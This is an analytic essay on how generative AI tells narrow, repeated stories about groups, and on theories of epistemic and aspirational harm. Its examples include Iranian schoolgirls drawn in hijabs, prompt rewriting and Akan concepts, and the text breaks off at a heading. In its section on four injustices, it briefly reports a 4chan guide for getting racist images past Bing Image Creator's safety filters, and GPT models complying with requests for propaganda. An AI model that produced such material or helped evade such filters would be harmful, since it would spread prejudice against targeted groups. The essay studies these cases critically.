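# How generative AI can confine people to restricted narratives, and the epistemic harm this causes

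## What it means for AI to keep people within a few stories

People use generative AI to write fiction, illustrate lessons, plan careers and look things up, so they now learn what others are like, and what they themselves might become, partly from the text, images and other media it produces. Researchers in computer science and philosophy worry that these systems tend to portray a given group through the same few stories, whatever the request. The worry is partly about insult and unfair treatment, and partly epistemic, meaning that it concerns what people are able to know, understand and imagine.

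In *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, Fazelpour and Magnani (2025) illustrate this worry with an informal test. Through ChatGPT, they asked DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a picture of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040, wording the request in several ways. The pictures had holographic tablets, drones and green architecture, but the girls still wore hijabs. Schoolgirls had been central to Iran's "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests, which challenged the mandatory hijab and wider restrictions on women. The 2022 crackdown on those protests killed more than 500 people (The Korea Times, *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures*, 2026).

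The language model added the headscarves when it expanded the short request into a long paragraph, which ChatGPT then sent to the image generator. Neither of the original requests mentioned headscarves or drones. One rewritten version put the girls in self-cleaning uniforms, "with hijabs featuring interactive displays for immersive learning", in front of a school whose walls change colour with the temperature. Another had "modern and stylish hijabs", solar panels, smart glass, and drones for security and delivery.

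Fazelpour and Magnani say that this was not a systematic audit, and they do not settle on a cause. The training data may contain few other stories about Iran or about the future. The people who rated the system's answers may have preferred this sort of picture. The cause may also be the rewriting step, or a cautious safeguard that treats new gadgets as neutral and political change as risky. A comparison with another country would help. If a request for Italian schoolgirls in 2040 also produced drones in an otherwise unchanged society, the pattern would have less to do with Iran than with stock images of the future. Nobody can now run that comparison on the same system, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 12 May 2026 as the API shutdown date for both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

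By September 2026, women in Tehran were sitting at outdoor cafes without headscarves while hard-liners pressed for a clampdown, according to The Korea Times. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* describes uncovered hair as commonplace, though the law remains and the change is uneven and contested. Neither source is directly about school uniforms, but a change missing from the pictures of 2040 had begun in public by 2026.

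### Stories that stand still and stories that are too few

A story about a group can be static, showing the group unchanged while the world around it changes, or restricted, showing the group in only a few roles or situations. It can have either fault without the other. A system might show Iranian women as surgeons, lorry drivers and football referees, all in headscarves, in every decade from 1990 to 2040. That would be static, but with a fairly wide range of roles. Another system might follow gay life accurately through fifty years of social change but present every episode as a quarrel with the family, which would be restricted without being static. The schoolgirls test gives some weak evidence of a static story, but it could hardly show a restricted one, since every request asked for the same scene.

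*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) defines a narrow representation as one that allows a marginalised group only a limited set of narratives, while dominant groups get the full range of human experience. The paper treats this as broader than stereotyping. A stereotype assigns an attribute to a group, for instance that queer people work in activism, whereas a narrow representation can also involve the settings and events that repeatedly appear around the group.

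Users cannot always get past the restriction by explicitly asking for something else. Jill Walker Rettberg's *How Generative AI Endangers Cultural Narratives*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how researchers asked the image generator Midjourney for Black physicians treating poor white children. It returned Black children. After several more attempts, the nearest result was a shirtless medicine man in feathers and beads, looking at a blond child in similar dress. This is one case on one system, and newer generators may well do better.

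The range of stories matters because people think with them. Fazelpour and Magnani use the term "interpretive resources" for the shared concepts, images, narratives and symbols with which people make sense of their experience and convey it to others. Philosophers also call these hermeneutical resources. Rettberg's example is *When the Robbers Came to Cardamom Town*, a children's book that almost everyone who grew up in Norway or Denmark after 1955 knows. Three comical thieves steal food because they are hungry. The townsfolk and a kind police officer catch and rehabilitate them, and they end up saving the town from a fire. Rettberg argues that the story supports the priority Norwegian criminal justice gives to rehabilitation, and that chatbots trained on largely American material may crowd it out with stories in which the villain comes to a bad end. Rettberg predicts this effect but does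 not measure it. The loss would matter because the book gives readers a ready-made way of thinking about a thief, which someone who knows only gangster films has to work out alone. Fazelpour and Magnani call such losses "aspirational harm" when they leave people less able to imagine possible selves or futures.

### How a generator arrives at an output

A text generator is a program trained to predict the next word or word fragment from the ones before. Developers train it by running an enormous body of writing through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. When a user types a request, the trained model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Each answer is therefore one of a huge number that the same request could have produced.

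Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Many start from random noise and refine it in small steps until it fits the request. OpenAI's 4o image model builds a picture much as a language model builds a sentence, according to Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*. With either method, things that often occur together in the training data tend to appear together in the generated images. If nearly every photograph captioned "Iranian schoolgirls" shows headscarves, because the law required them, then nearly every generated image will show them too, and adding "2040" to the request may do little to change this.

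A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on people's judgements. In preference tuning, raters (people, or sometimes other AI models) rank several answers to the same request, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the raters' social position influences the model through this process, and that project managers or paying clients often decide which values the raters should reward. Tuning changes which answers every later user is likely to get, and it can reduce the variety of answers while improving their quality.

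The schoolgirls in the picture were given hijabs through prompt expansion, in which a model rewrites the user's request. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page for software developers, states that the main language model does this automatically to get better results. In its example, a request for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf" doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised version gives it to the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a heartwarming style. The AI has to fill such gaps because the picture must show the scarf somewhere. It also has to fill gaps in requests about people, where its choices may be less harmless.

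*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines how three commercial systems from OpenAI and Google rewrite users' prompts before generating images. Users typically cannot turn this off, and the revised text is visible through the programming interfaces but not on the websites. The team wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and submitted each one in English with no country named, then for 31 combinations of language and place. The revised prompts for the United States were closest to those with no country named. The systems added snow, pine and birch to prompts for Finland, even when the subject was advertising or politics, and pyramids and sphinxes to prompts for Egypt.

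To test whether the stereotyped text changes the images, Urman and colleagues fed both original and revised prompts to two open image models that have no rewriting step. Kangaroos and outback scenes became distinctive of the images for Australia, and cobblestones and pubs of those for the United Kingdom, only with the revised prompts. This is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped images, though the main experiment covered only four English-speaking countries and the rewriting step of one system. *Aligned but Stereotypical* (2025) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that, for prompts about occupations, the demographic traits in the intermediate text matched those in the finished image 64% of the time.

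India was a partial exception in the experiment by Urman and colleagues, because the image models produced bindis and dhotis from the bare request, even without the rewriting. DALL-E might likewise have drawn Iranian schoolgirls in headscarves from the bare request, but the expanded prompts already mentioned headscarves, so we can't tell from them whether it would have.

### What kind of harm this could be

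Work on fairness in AI usually separates two kinds of harm. Allocative harm comes from distributing jobs, money or services unfairly. In an example from Fazelpour and Magnani, a system misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers, which shuts them out of a university's hiring pipeline. Representational harm comes from portraying a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it. A language model that links "CEO" with male pronouns by default does this kind of harm even if no woman loses a job because of it.

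Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, sort the second kind by what an utterance does to a group:

- Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and makes some trait a mark of true membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" is their example. Flattering and neutral versions count as well, among them the myth of the "model minority".
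- Demeaning lowers a group by setting it apart, without making the trait a test of membership. Slurs and comparisons with animals belong here, and so does praise that reduces people to one quality, such as how brave they are in adversity.
- Erasure makes the social world look simpler than it is, by denying that a group exists, or by running two groups together.

Corvi and colleagues also distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects in the world, which stops an auditor from treating a count of offensive sentences as a measure of harm. Some effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, require studies of people over time. They acknowledge that their scheme covers only language and looks for particular behaviours, whereas other approaches compare distributions. Because of these limits, an auditor using the scheme would not easily find anything to flag in a cheerful picture of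 girls with tablets.

If the schoolgirls' pictures do a representational harm, the best candidate is erasure, and erasure is hard to establish because the evidence is something missing. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, a paper about systems that process language, list six things that anyone who alleges it must specify. The expanded prompts are text, so the list fits them well enough:

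| What the claim must specify | In the schoolgirls case |
|---|---|
| The target: who or what disappears | The hope of schooling without a compulsory headscarf |
| The object of analysis: where to look | The expanded prompts |
| Background conditions: the unjust pattern that the output should not reproduce | The state's suppression of that hope |
| Base knowledge: what the output should reflect | Among other things, news coverage of the 2022 protests |
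| An alternative that reproduces the pattern less | A batch of prompts in which some girls are bareheaded |
| De-emphasis: how the actual output falls short of the alternative | Both published prompts specify hijabs |

Setting out the claim this way shows where a sceptic could challenge it. A sceptic could reject the base knowledge and say that "in 2040" is a request for futuristic scenery, with no bearing on politics. A sceptic could also object to the alternative, because many Iranian girls may want to wear a headscarf in 2040, and a generator that removed it by default would impose a different story on them. This second objection seems partly right. It rules out showing bare heads in every picture, but it doesn't rule out showing a mixture.

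### Why one output settles little

A mixture is a property of many outputs, not of a single picture. Ghosal and colleagues show the same thing in text. They had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, play a man chatting with a friend about the coming holidays. As a "cis man", one whose gender matches his sex at birth, the character talked about ageing parents and a small family gathering. As a "gay man", he complained that an aunt had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". The researchers find neither reply problematic by itself. Plenty of gay men have relatives who ask such questions. The replies become a problem only when gay characters repeatedly talk about conflict over their identity while other characters talk about travel and food.

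A participant in *Going PLACES* (2026), a project that asked people in the Global South to look for failures in image generators, found that the prompt "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. Even if each picture were accurate, a viewer from Karnataka, in the south, would never see a wedding from home.

A filter that checks outputs one by one will catch a slur, and should, since a single slur does harm, but it will pass every one of the holiday stories. To find a narrow representation, an assessor has to draw many outputs for the same request and compare their distribution with another. Small samples are misleading because, even if ten pictures out of ten show headscarves, the true share without them could still be as high as about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. A hundred out of a hundred lowers that upper limit to about 3%.

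It is harder to decide what AI portrayals should be compared with, and much of the disagreement in this field is about that choice. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) argue against the obvious standard, accuracy about the world as it is. Groups have disputed and shifting boundaries, and nobody has clear authority to say what portrays them correctly. An accurate portrayal can also help keep a hierarchy in place. They cite older image searches in which "doctors" returned mostly men and "nurses" mostly women, roughly matching the American workforce of the time. Their own test is whether a portrayal undermines people's ability to take part in society as equals. This explains the schoolgirls case better than accuracy does, because a picture can accurately show a classroom where the state dictates what the girls wear. But they concede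 that no objective marker shows when the test is met, which makes it difficult for auditors to apply under a deadline.

Ghosal and colleagues use a more workable standard, which compares different groups' stories under the same neutral request. Real differences can justify different stories. Queer workers in India do face more discrimination, so their stories may properly include more of it when the request is about discrimination, but a request about the holidays doesn't justify this. Two groups' stories would still pass this standard if they were equally dull and uniform.

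There is a fair objection to all this, which is that no reader ever meets a distribution. Each person sees a handful of outputs, and a pattern visible only to an auditor with thousands of samples might harm nobody. Fazelpour and Magnani reply in effect that a few companies' systems supply a growing share of what everyone sees, so that the distribution reaches the public even if no individual sees all of it. Whether it then changes what people believe or hope for is an empirical question, and counting headscarves will not answer it. Someone who has to judge a particular system therefore needs answers to several questions, in this order:

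1. Who suffers the alleged harm, and does it concern their standing, their share of resources, their ability to understand and convey their experience, or what they can imagine for themselves?
2. What does the system produce over many draws, for this group and for others, and how much do the outputs differ from one another?
3. At which stage does the pattern enter: the data, the tuning, the rewriting of the request or the final draw?
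4. Does exposure to these outputs change what readers believe, what writers write, or what either group thinks possible?
5. Which remedy widens the range without fixing a new story in place of the old one, and what say do the people described have in judging the result?

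## How people can be wronged as knowers

Philosophers use the term "epistemic injustice" for unfair treatment of someone in their capacity to know things, make sense of their experience and tell others about it. A system can tell the same few stories about a group without causing this kind of harm. If every gay character in its holiday stories quarrels with an aunt, gay readers may find this tiresome or insulting but still know as much as before and explain themselves as easily. Miranda Fricker coined the term in a 2007 book. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) applies it to text and image generators, and notes that Black feminist scholars had explored similar ideas earlier and that critics fault Fricker for not fully acknowledging them.

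### Disbelief and missing words

In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) takes an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie, and says so to Dickie's father, Herbert Greenleaf. He answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." She is right, but he dismisses her because he shares a common view of women as intuitive rather than rational. This is testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. Greenleaf may mean it kindly, but his prejudice also harms him, since he fails to learn who killed his son.

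Hearers have to decide quickly whom to believe, so they rely on generalisations, such as how far family doctors can be trusted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains that, for Fricker, a mistaken judgement of credibility does no ethical or epistemic harm if no prejudice lies behind it. Its example is Solomon, a boy who grows up in a small farming community believing that women are poor at abstract thought. Nothing he sees there contradicts the belief, so he is mistaken but not to blame. If he kept the belief after studying beside very able women at university, it would be prejudice, because he would be holding on to a disparaging idea against the evidence, out of bad feeling towards the group.

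Prejudice can also affect people when nobody quite believes it. Fricker locates it in the shared social imagination, in pictures of what women or working-class people are like, and thinks that Marge might fall silent even if she knew the picture was false. Sometimes no individual like Greenleaf is involved. Fricker imagines a group whose members rarely vote because everyone, themselves included, pictures them as the wrong sort of people for politics ("People like us aren't political"). This is closer than Marge's case to the worry about repeated stories, since a shared image restricts what people do without anyone giving an order. But Fricker offers it as an example of social power, and it isn't testimonial injustice, because nobody has spoken and been disbelieved.

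Hermeneutical injustice concerns the concepts people have for making sense of what happens to them. *Hermeneutical Injustice* (Falbo, 2022) retells Fricker's main example, Carmita Wood, who left her job in a physics department at Cornell University after persistent sexual advances from her boss. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had to explain why she had quit. The term "sexual harassment" was not yet in use, so she gave "personal reasons", and her claim failed.

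Falbo breaks Fricker's account into three conditions. First, a person's experience is unintelligible, either to the person or to others. Second, the people in that setting do not share the concepts that would make it intelligible. Third, those concepts are missing because of hermeneutical marginalisation, meaning that the person's group has had an unfairly small part in making the concepts everyone uses. In Wood's case, women had little say in the legal and political settings that determined what counted as a good reason for leaving a job. Wood herself probably understood her trouble, since she took it to a feminist consciousness-raising group, but she clearly could not make it understood on an official form.

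Stories about gay men's holidays don't closely resemble either example, since they involve no witness giving evidence and no missing word. Several later accounts fit these stories better because they no longer assume that the problem must be something missing.

### Concepts that exist but have no effect

People can have the concepts they need to understand their experience even when decision-makers lack them. In a later passage quoted by Bartlett (2022) in *Children and Marginalization*, Fricker accepts that someone may understand her experience and explain it easily within her own community, yet fail to make it clear to the institutions to which she has to complain. When shared concepts are inadequate, groups often develop their own interpretive tools, a practice that Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls "hermeneutical dissent".

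Gaile Pohlhaus asks why those tools so often fail to spread. Her *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012) starts from the idea that knowing is social, because people's position in society affects what they have reason to notice and because they depend on one another for concepts. Someone in a comfortable position can therefore do without concepts that others developed to describe a less comfortable one. Pohlhaus uses the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a marginalised group already has a better way of understanding some part of the world, and dominant people could learn it but go on misunderstanding. Kim Q. Hall applies the idea to gender in *The Routledge Handbook of Epistemic Injustice* (Kidd, Medina and Pohlhaus, 2017). Queer theorists have long argued that two fixed categories describe many people's lives poorly, and Hall sees wilful ignorance in some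 of the responses they get.

*A Cautionary Tale* (Dotson, 2012) introduced contributory injustice, which is what such ignorance does to the speaker. As Falbo summarises it, a dominant hearer chooses to interpret the speaker with prejudiced concepts when more accurate ones from the marginalised community are available, so the speaker cannot add to shared knowledge. A hearer who had no way of learning the better concepts might fail the speaker just as badly, but would not commit this injustice, because they made no such choice.

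José Medina distinguishes between a group being unseen, because others ignore it or cannot make it out, and being visible but misread, because false and distorted stories are attached to it. Kay and colleagues, who report the distinction, call these "recognition deficits" and "misrecognition". An image generator that never draws an Iranian schoolgirl without a headscarf leaves girls who do not wear one unseen. The holiday stories are harder to classify because gay men do appear in them. The details about each man's aunt could easily be true, so the group is misread only if true stories can distort by being told too often.

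Falbo's own proposal allows for this. She argues that an oversupply of distorting concepts can do as much damage as a missing concept, and calls this "positive" hermeneutical injustice because it comes from concepts that are present. Her example is Chanel Miller, whom Brock Turner, a student swimmer at Stanford University, sexually assaulted while she was unconscious. Miller knew what had happened to her, and everyone involved had the concept of a rapist. But many people picture rapists as strangers and monsters, and Turner matched another familiar picture, the "golden boy" who does well at sport and school. His father wrote to the judge about his swimming and his friendships, and a childhood friend wrote that he was the furthest thing from a monster. The judge gave him six months in jail, of which he served three. Falbo argues that the idea of the golden boy had crowded out the accurate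 concept. It did not do so completely, since the court had already convicted Turner, but it affected the sentence and much of what people said about Miller afterwards.

An image can crowd out an accurate concept even if it is affectionate. Falbo draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's work on "controlling images" of Black women, such as the "mammy", a loyal servant who looks after a white family more lovingly than her own. Collins argues that this figure made Black women's confinement to domestic work seem natural and became a standard for judging any Black woman who wanted something else. Falbo requires more than a large number of similar stories. An accurate concept must be in general use, a distorting one must stop people from applying it in a case that matters, and the distorting one must prevail because some groups have more power than others over which concepts people use.

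Generative AI also seems to close gaps when the missing concepts are well documented in widely used languages, and this is a real benefit. Language models are trained on a great deal of what marginalised groups have written about themselves. A woman in Wood's position could now describe her boss's behaviour to a chatbot in her own words, get the term "sexual harassment" within seconds, and ask for a letter to the insurance office.

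*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) cites Helm and colleagues' argument that language technology is precise in the languages of dominant groups but much less able to represent concepts specific to marginalised communities. People can also have a concept without applying it. Falbo compares the people who would not call Turner a rapist to someone who knows what fruit is but doesn't think of an avocado as one. A model may likewise define a concept correctly when a user asks but never use it unprompted in a story or a piece of advice. An auditor can check for this by comparing the model's definitions with its stories and advice.

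A concept can also lose its point when it passes from a marginalised group into dominant use without its context, which *Concepts and Contexts* calls "hermeneutical bastardization". Disability activists, for example, developed the idea of disability pride to oppose the view of disability as a tragedy. A model could easily use the phrase in yet another story about somebody bravely overcoming a tragedy. And even if Wood had the right words, the insurance office could still refuse to accept them, which is the kind of failure that Pohlhaus and Dotson describe.

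Another account concerns value judgements that look like facts. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, take from the philosopher Bell the idea of a "descriptive masquerade", in which a word seems only to describe but largely conveys a value judgement. Their example is "obesity", which people treat as a neutral description although it carries ideas about discipline and worth. A story that introduces a woman of forty as "still single" does the same on a small scale. Bell's account requires both that an evaluation is present and that the wording hides it. The judgement is then hard to dispute because readers don't notice it. Such concealment isn't necessarily an injustice, but it could help to keep one of Falbo's distorting concepts in use.

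### Four injustices attributed to generative AI

Kay and colleagues adapt Fricker's two categories to generative AI and divide each in two. Testimonial injustice can be "amplified", when a model reproduces prejudice from its training data, or "manipulative", when people use the model to fabricate it. Hermeneutical injustice can be "ignorance", when a model lacks the means to interpret some group's experience, or unequal "access" to information.

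Kay and colleagues' example of amplification is a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In January 2023, its staff asked GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, for false stories from NewsGuard's database, and it complied with 80 of 100 requests. In March, GPT-4 complied with all of them. GPT-3.5 wrote propaganda denying the internment of Uyghurs in China and repeated the lie that bereaved parents from the 2018 Parkland school shooting were actors. Both stories discredit witnesses. The models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The test also fits the category poorly, because NewsGuard deliberately asked for falsehoods, which looks more like manipulation under Kay and colleagues' definitions. They concede that the test was a simulation.

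*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) gives a clearer, hypothetical case. An immigrant called Immanuel asks a city's official chatbot how to find housing in the centre. The chatbot replies that immigrants shouldn't live there because of crime, which contradicts the city's policy. Immanuel asked an ordinary question, and the prejudice in the reply came from the training data.

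Kay and colleagues illustrate manipulative testimonial injustice with a case from 4chan, an anonymous message board where users shared a guide to getting white supremacist images past the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. Researchers at Bellingcat, an investigative news group, reproduced the abuse and obtained antisemitic, Islamophobic and racist pictures. Such propaganda can make people less willing to believe members of the groups it targets. Because the users supplied the prejudice, it is easy to identify, but the case has little bearing on AI systems that produce narrow stories when nobody has asked for them.

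Where no user supplies the prejudice, there is an obvious difficulty. Testimonial injustice needs a hearer who disbelieves a speaker out of prejudice, and a text generator bears no ill will and, when it writes a story, isn't assessing anyone's evidence. Three replies are available, of unequal strength:

- Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, follows the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, for whom all understanding rests on "prejudices" in the sense of prior assumptions. A model certainly has those. But so does every harmless interpretation, so this changes the meaning of the word without meeting the objection.
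- Mollema describes AI systems as "quasi-knowers", which carry out tasks such as classifying and summarising without intelligence or intentions of their own. This makes it reasonable to treat a system as a party to an exchange. It supplies no prejudice.
- Kay and colleagues make a person the hearer. People give the machine too much credibility, and believe its account over that of the person it discredits.

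The last reply is the best, but it requires showing that people do trust the system over the witness. Mollema gives a plausible reason to expect this, though not a measurement of it. Chatbots are usually right about familiar matters, such as the capital of France, so users often have no particular reason to doubt them on unfamiliar ones.

Solomon's case helps settle the rest of the dispute. A model trained on one-sided writing resembles Solomon before he left home, because it has picked up a false generalisation from its surroundings and cannot sensibly be blamed for it. Its developers, however, can read complaints and audits. If they learn that the system portrays a group's word as unreliable and do nothing, they are more like Solomon at university, provided that the reason is prejudice rather than, say, a shortage of staff. An organisation that lets a system assess people's statements is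 a hearer in a fuller sense. Mollema discusses Miragoli's example of an automated system that rejects an asylum applicant who has given all the right information. A model therefore does not commit testimonial injustice by writing a biased story, but the people who run or trust it may well do so.

This objection does not apply to hermeneutical injustice, which has no individual culprit even among humans because the prejudice behind it is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, structural. Nobody in the insurance office had to dislike Carmita Wood for her to suffer it. A system of any kind contributes to this injustice if its outputs help to keep some group's experience unintelligible.

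### The American smile

Kay and colleagues use the term "generative hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where a model erases or misportrays a group because it lacks cultural understanding. Their example comes from a March 2023 blog post by Gurfinkel about a slideshow made with Midjourney. The pictures imagine a time traveller taking group selfies with people from different periods. Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and other groups appear in traditional dress, and nearly everyone smiles broadly at the camera.

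Gurfinkel saw modern American culture in those faces. The post compared the pictures with historical photographs and with images from places such as Eastern Europe, where people smile less readily for a camera. It argued that if one kind of smile spreads everywhere, some variety of feeling is lost, because cultures differ in what they show and perhaps in what they feel. The slideshow also showed Spanish conquistadors grinning beside Aztec warriors, as though the conquest had been friendly. Kay and colleagues conclude that by misrecognising these groups, Midjourney erased part of the experience of every culture that isn't American.

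The selfie format may partly explain the smiles, since people usually smile in selfies. Formal portraits of the same groups, or pictures of villagers at work, would have better tested whether the generator gives everyone an American smile. The conquistadors' smiles are harder to excuse, because that meeting was not cheerful, whatever the genre of the picture.

Even if the smile does turn up everywhere, it is unclear whom it wrongs as a knower. The samurai are dead, and although a viewer who comes away with a false idea of sixteenth-century Mexico has lost some knowledge, a bad costume drama can do the same, and nobody calls that an epistemic injustice. Kay and colleagues answer that societies need an honest and varied record of the past to build shared concepts. That is a good reason to want better pictures, but it describes a loss to everybody, whereas Fricker's account begins with a particular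 person who cannot get something important understood.

Gurfinkel's contrast with Eastern Europe suggests who that person might be. A Polish nurse in Chicago, for example, might have patients who take her serious face for coldness. She knows what her expression means, and people in Poland would too. If seeing many smiling pictures made her patients more certain that friendly people smile, and they misjudged her as a result, she would have the kind of complaint Falbo describes. The slideshow provides the pictures but no evidence that they have this effect. False or dull portrayals become candidates for epistemic injustice when they hinder someone in understanding or conveying an experience that it is in that person's interest to have understood, not merely by being false or dull.

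Access injustice raises a similar doubt about classification. In a study that Kay and colleagues describe, Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, and its answers differed between the languages of the two sides. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave lower figures on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, the figures were higher in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in one case the model was more likely to deny that the strike had happened when asked in Hebrew.

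This is a bad result, but the Hebrew and Turkish readers lacked a correct number, not the concepts needed to understand it. The harm seems better described as an unfair distribution of information, which, according to Mollema, Fricker recognised in later work as a kind of epistemic injustice. Kay and colleagues make a stronger point when they add that low figures can undermine people who criticise the strikes, because that affects who is believed. In another of their examples, many African American users found speech recognition hard to control unless they changed the way they spoke, which places the burden directly on people who already have less power.

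### What repetition may erase

Mollema thinks these four categories leave something out. A model might portray a community accurately whenever someone asks about it, yet never use that community's ideas to explain anything. He calls the result "generative hermeneutical erasure". Models treat what is statistically rare as marginal, which suppresses differences between ways of knowing until people stop using the rarer concepts.

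Mollema illustrates this with ideas of the Akan people of Ghana. *Okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* is an activating principle in a person, *mogya* is blood as the source of human sociability, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body, what drives a person, why humans are social beings and how fatherhood shapes children. He reports that no answer to such questions will mention the Akan concepts. He grants that a model can define them on request, but its failure to mention them otherwise is also his answer to the claim that models have already been trained on what marginalised groups wrote.

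Four questions to one chatbot are weak evidence. Nothing in them pointed to Ghana, and Mollema says that a model shouldn't give Akan answers by default. A better test would ask the questions in Twi, the main Akan language, or say that they came from a school in Kumasi, and then check what the answers leave out. Mollema cites one broader finding, by Atari and colleagues, who had ChatGPT group sets of three words. Given "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", someone grouping by category would pair bread with lettuce, while someone grouping by function would pair it with the oven. ChatGPT strongly favoured categories, as people in rich Western countries tend to, while people elsewhere more often grouped by function.

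His other example works less well. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused to say who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. This keeps a public figure out of view, but the obvious explanation is censorship, and Mollema's definition is about Western ideas drowning out rarer ones because they appear more often.

Mollema considers the objection that cultures overlap. Drivers everywhere know what an "E" on the fuel gauge means, and people everywhere take an umbrella when it looks like rain. He replies that models reinforce these shared ideas because they are so common, while ideas particular to one culture disappear. The reply is sound, but it shows only which concepts are at risk, whereas the word "erasure" implies that they are vanishing. Establishing that would require evidence that Akan speakers use *sunsum* less as they use chatbots more, which Mollema predicts but doesn't test.

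Generative AI can also narrow the meaning of everyday words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would ordinarily work out the meaning. For example, a parent might ask whether a film is "appropriate" for a child, or a manager might ask which applicant is the most "qualified", which could mean productive, good at leading or easy to work with, and get back only a name. In 2023, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books describing "sex acts" asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. A yes or no answer hides the fact that the Bible is a borderline case under that wording.

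People settle the meanings of words all the time, of course. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept this, and say that a model often has to choose in order to be useful. They give three reasons for treating models differently:

1. The same few systems answer an enormous number of questions, so any habit of interpretation spreads widely.
2. Users tend to take a fluent, confident answer as final, when they might have argued with a friend.
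3. A court or a medical body that defines a term has named members and a procedure for appeal, and a chatbot usually has neither.

The second reason is a guess about users, and the paper presents it as one. The third seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on how users behave.

Narrow stories can involve the same process. A user who asks for a tale about a "successful" woman or a "normal" family leaves the system to decide what that word means. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, research by Wright found that models described value-laden ideas such as "democracy" and "free speech" in only a few generic ways, and that rarer but reasonable readings effectively disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "hermeneutic capture" for cases where models settle contested terms in the same way and that way suits the outlook of particular groups. This would be a matter of justice, whereas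 if a model merely picks the blandest meaning, everyone loses a little and no group has a special complaint.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had several models judge scenarios by the written principles that Anthropic, an AI company, uses in training. The models disagreed on what counts as humanity's benefit in 85% of scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take this as a sign that each model is making a hidden moral choice, though it might reassure someone worried about uniformity. They add that agreement might have been even more troubling, because it would have looked like proof of a single correct reading. If agreement and disagreement both support their account, then comparing models cannot test it, which is a weakness. A better test is whether the person affected can see that there were other meanings and can contest the one the system chose.

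### What has to be shown

These accounts require different evidence, most of which lies outside the AI's outputs. Anyone who alleges any kind of hermeneutical injustice should name the concept, image or story in question, because philosophers are often unclear about what counts as an interpretive resource (*What Are Hermeneutical Resources?*, 2025). The person who suffers any of these kinds need not belong to the marginalised group. In *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, Clanchy (2023) argues that it is enough if some group's marginalisation stops a person from making something significant about themselves understood. An example might be a straight man who is abused at home and whose employer has only heard of women suffering domestic abuse, if he is not understood because some group has been shut out of making the concepts.

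A large sample of the gay men's holiday stories could establish that the system keeps returning to family conflict. A claim of positive hermeneutical injustice would also require showing that real people, perhaps colleagues or doctors, misunderstand a gay man because that story comes to mind first. The claim that the stories limit what he can imagine for himself is separate and has its own conditions.

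| Kind of injustice | What outputs can show | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Testimonial | The system disparages a group's word or contradicts its witnesses | A person or institution relied on this and gave a speaker too little credibility, out of prejudice |
| Hermeneutical, through a gap | The system cannot supply the concept, even on request | Someone cannot make an important experience understood, and the concept is missing because a group had too little say |
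| Wilful ignorance and contributory injustice | The system uses a worse concept where the group has a better one | Developers or users could have learned the better concept, kept to the worse one, and so shut out what the group had to contribute |
| Positive hermeneutical | One distorting image dominates, although an accurate concept is in general use | The image stops people from applying the accurate concept in a case that matters, and unequal power keeps it in place |
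| Unequal access | Answers are worse, or differ in substance, by language or group | People depend on the answers, and the disadvantage follows an unfair difference in power |
| Generative hermeneutical erasure | Local concepts are absent even when the request calls for them | People used those concepts before, and use them less because they rely on the system |
| Ambiguity collapse, where it is unjust | The system gives one reading of a contested term and hides the others | The readings that lose are regularly those of a group with little power to contest the choice |

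## How people can be left able to imagine less

Accounts of hermeneutical injustice concern people's understanding of what has already happened to them. Carmita Wood, for example, could not get officials to understand what had happened to her. These accounts don't easily cover a girl who has never thought of becoming an engineer, because she has no such experience to report and may not notice that anything is missing. Fazelpour and Magnani developed the concept of aspirational harm for cases like hers, starting from a psychological theory about how people perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

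### From climbing stairs to imagining a life

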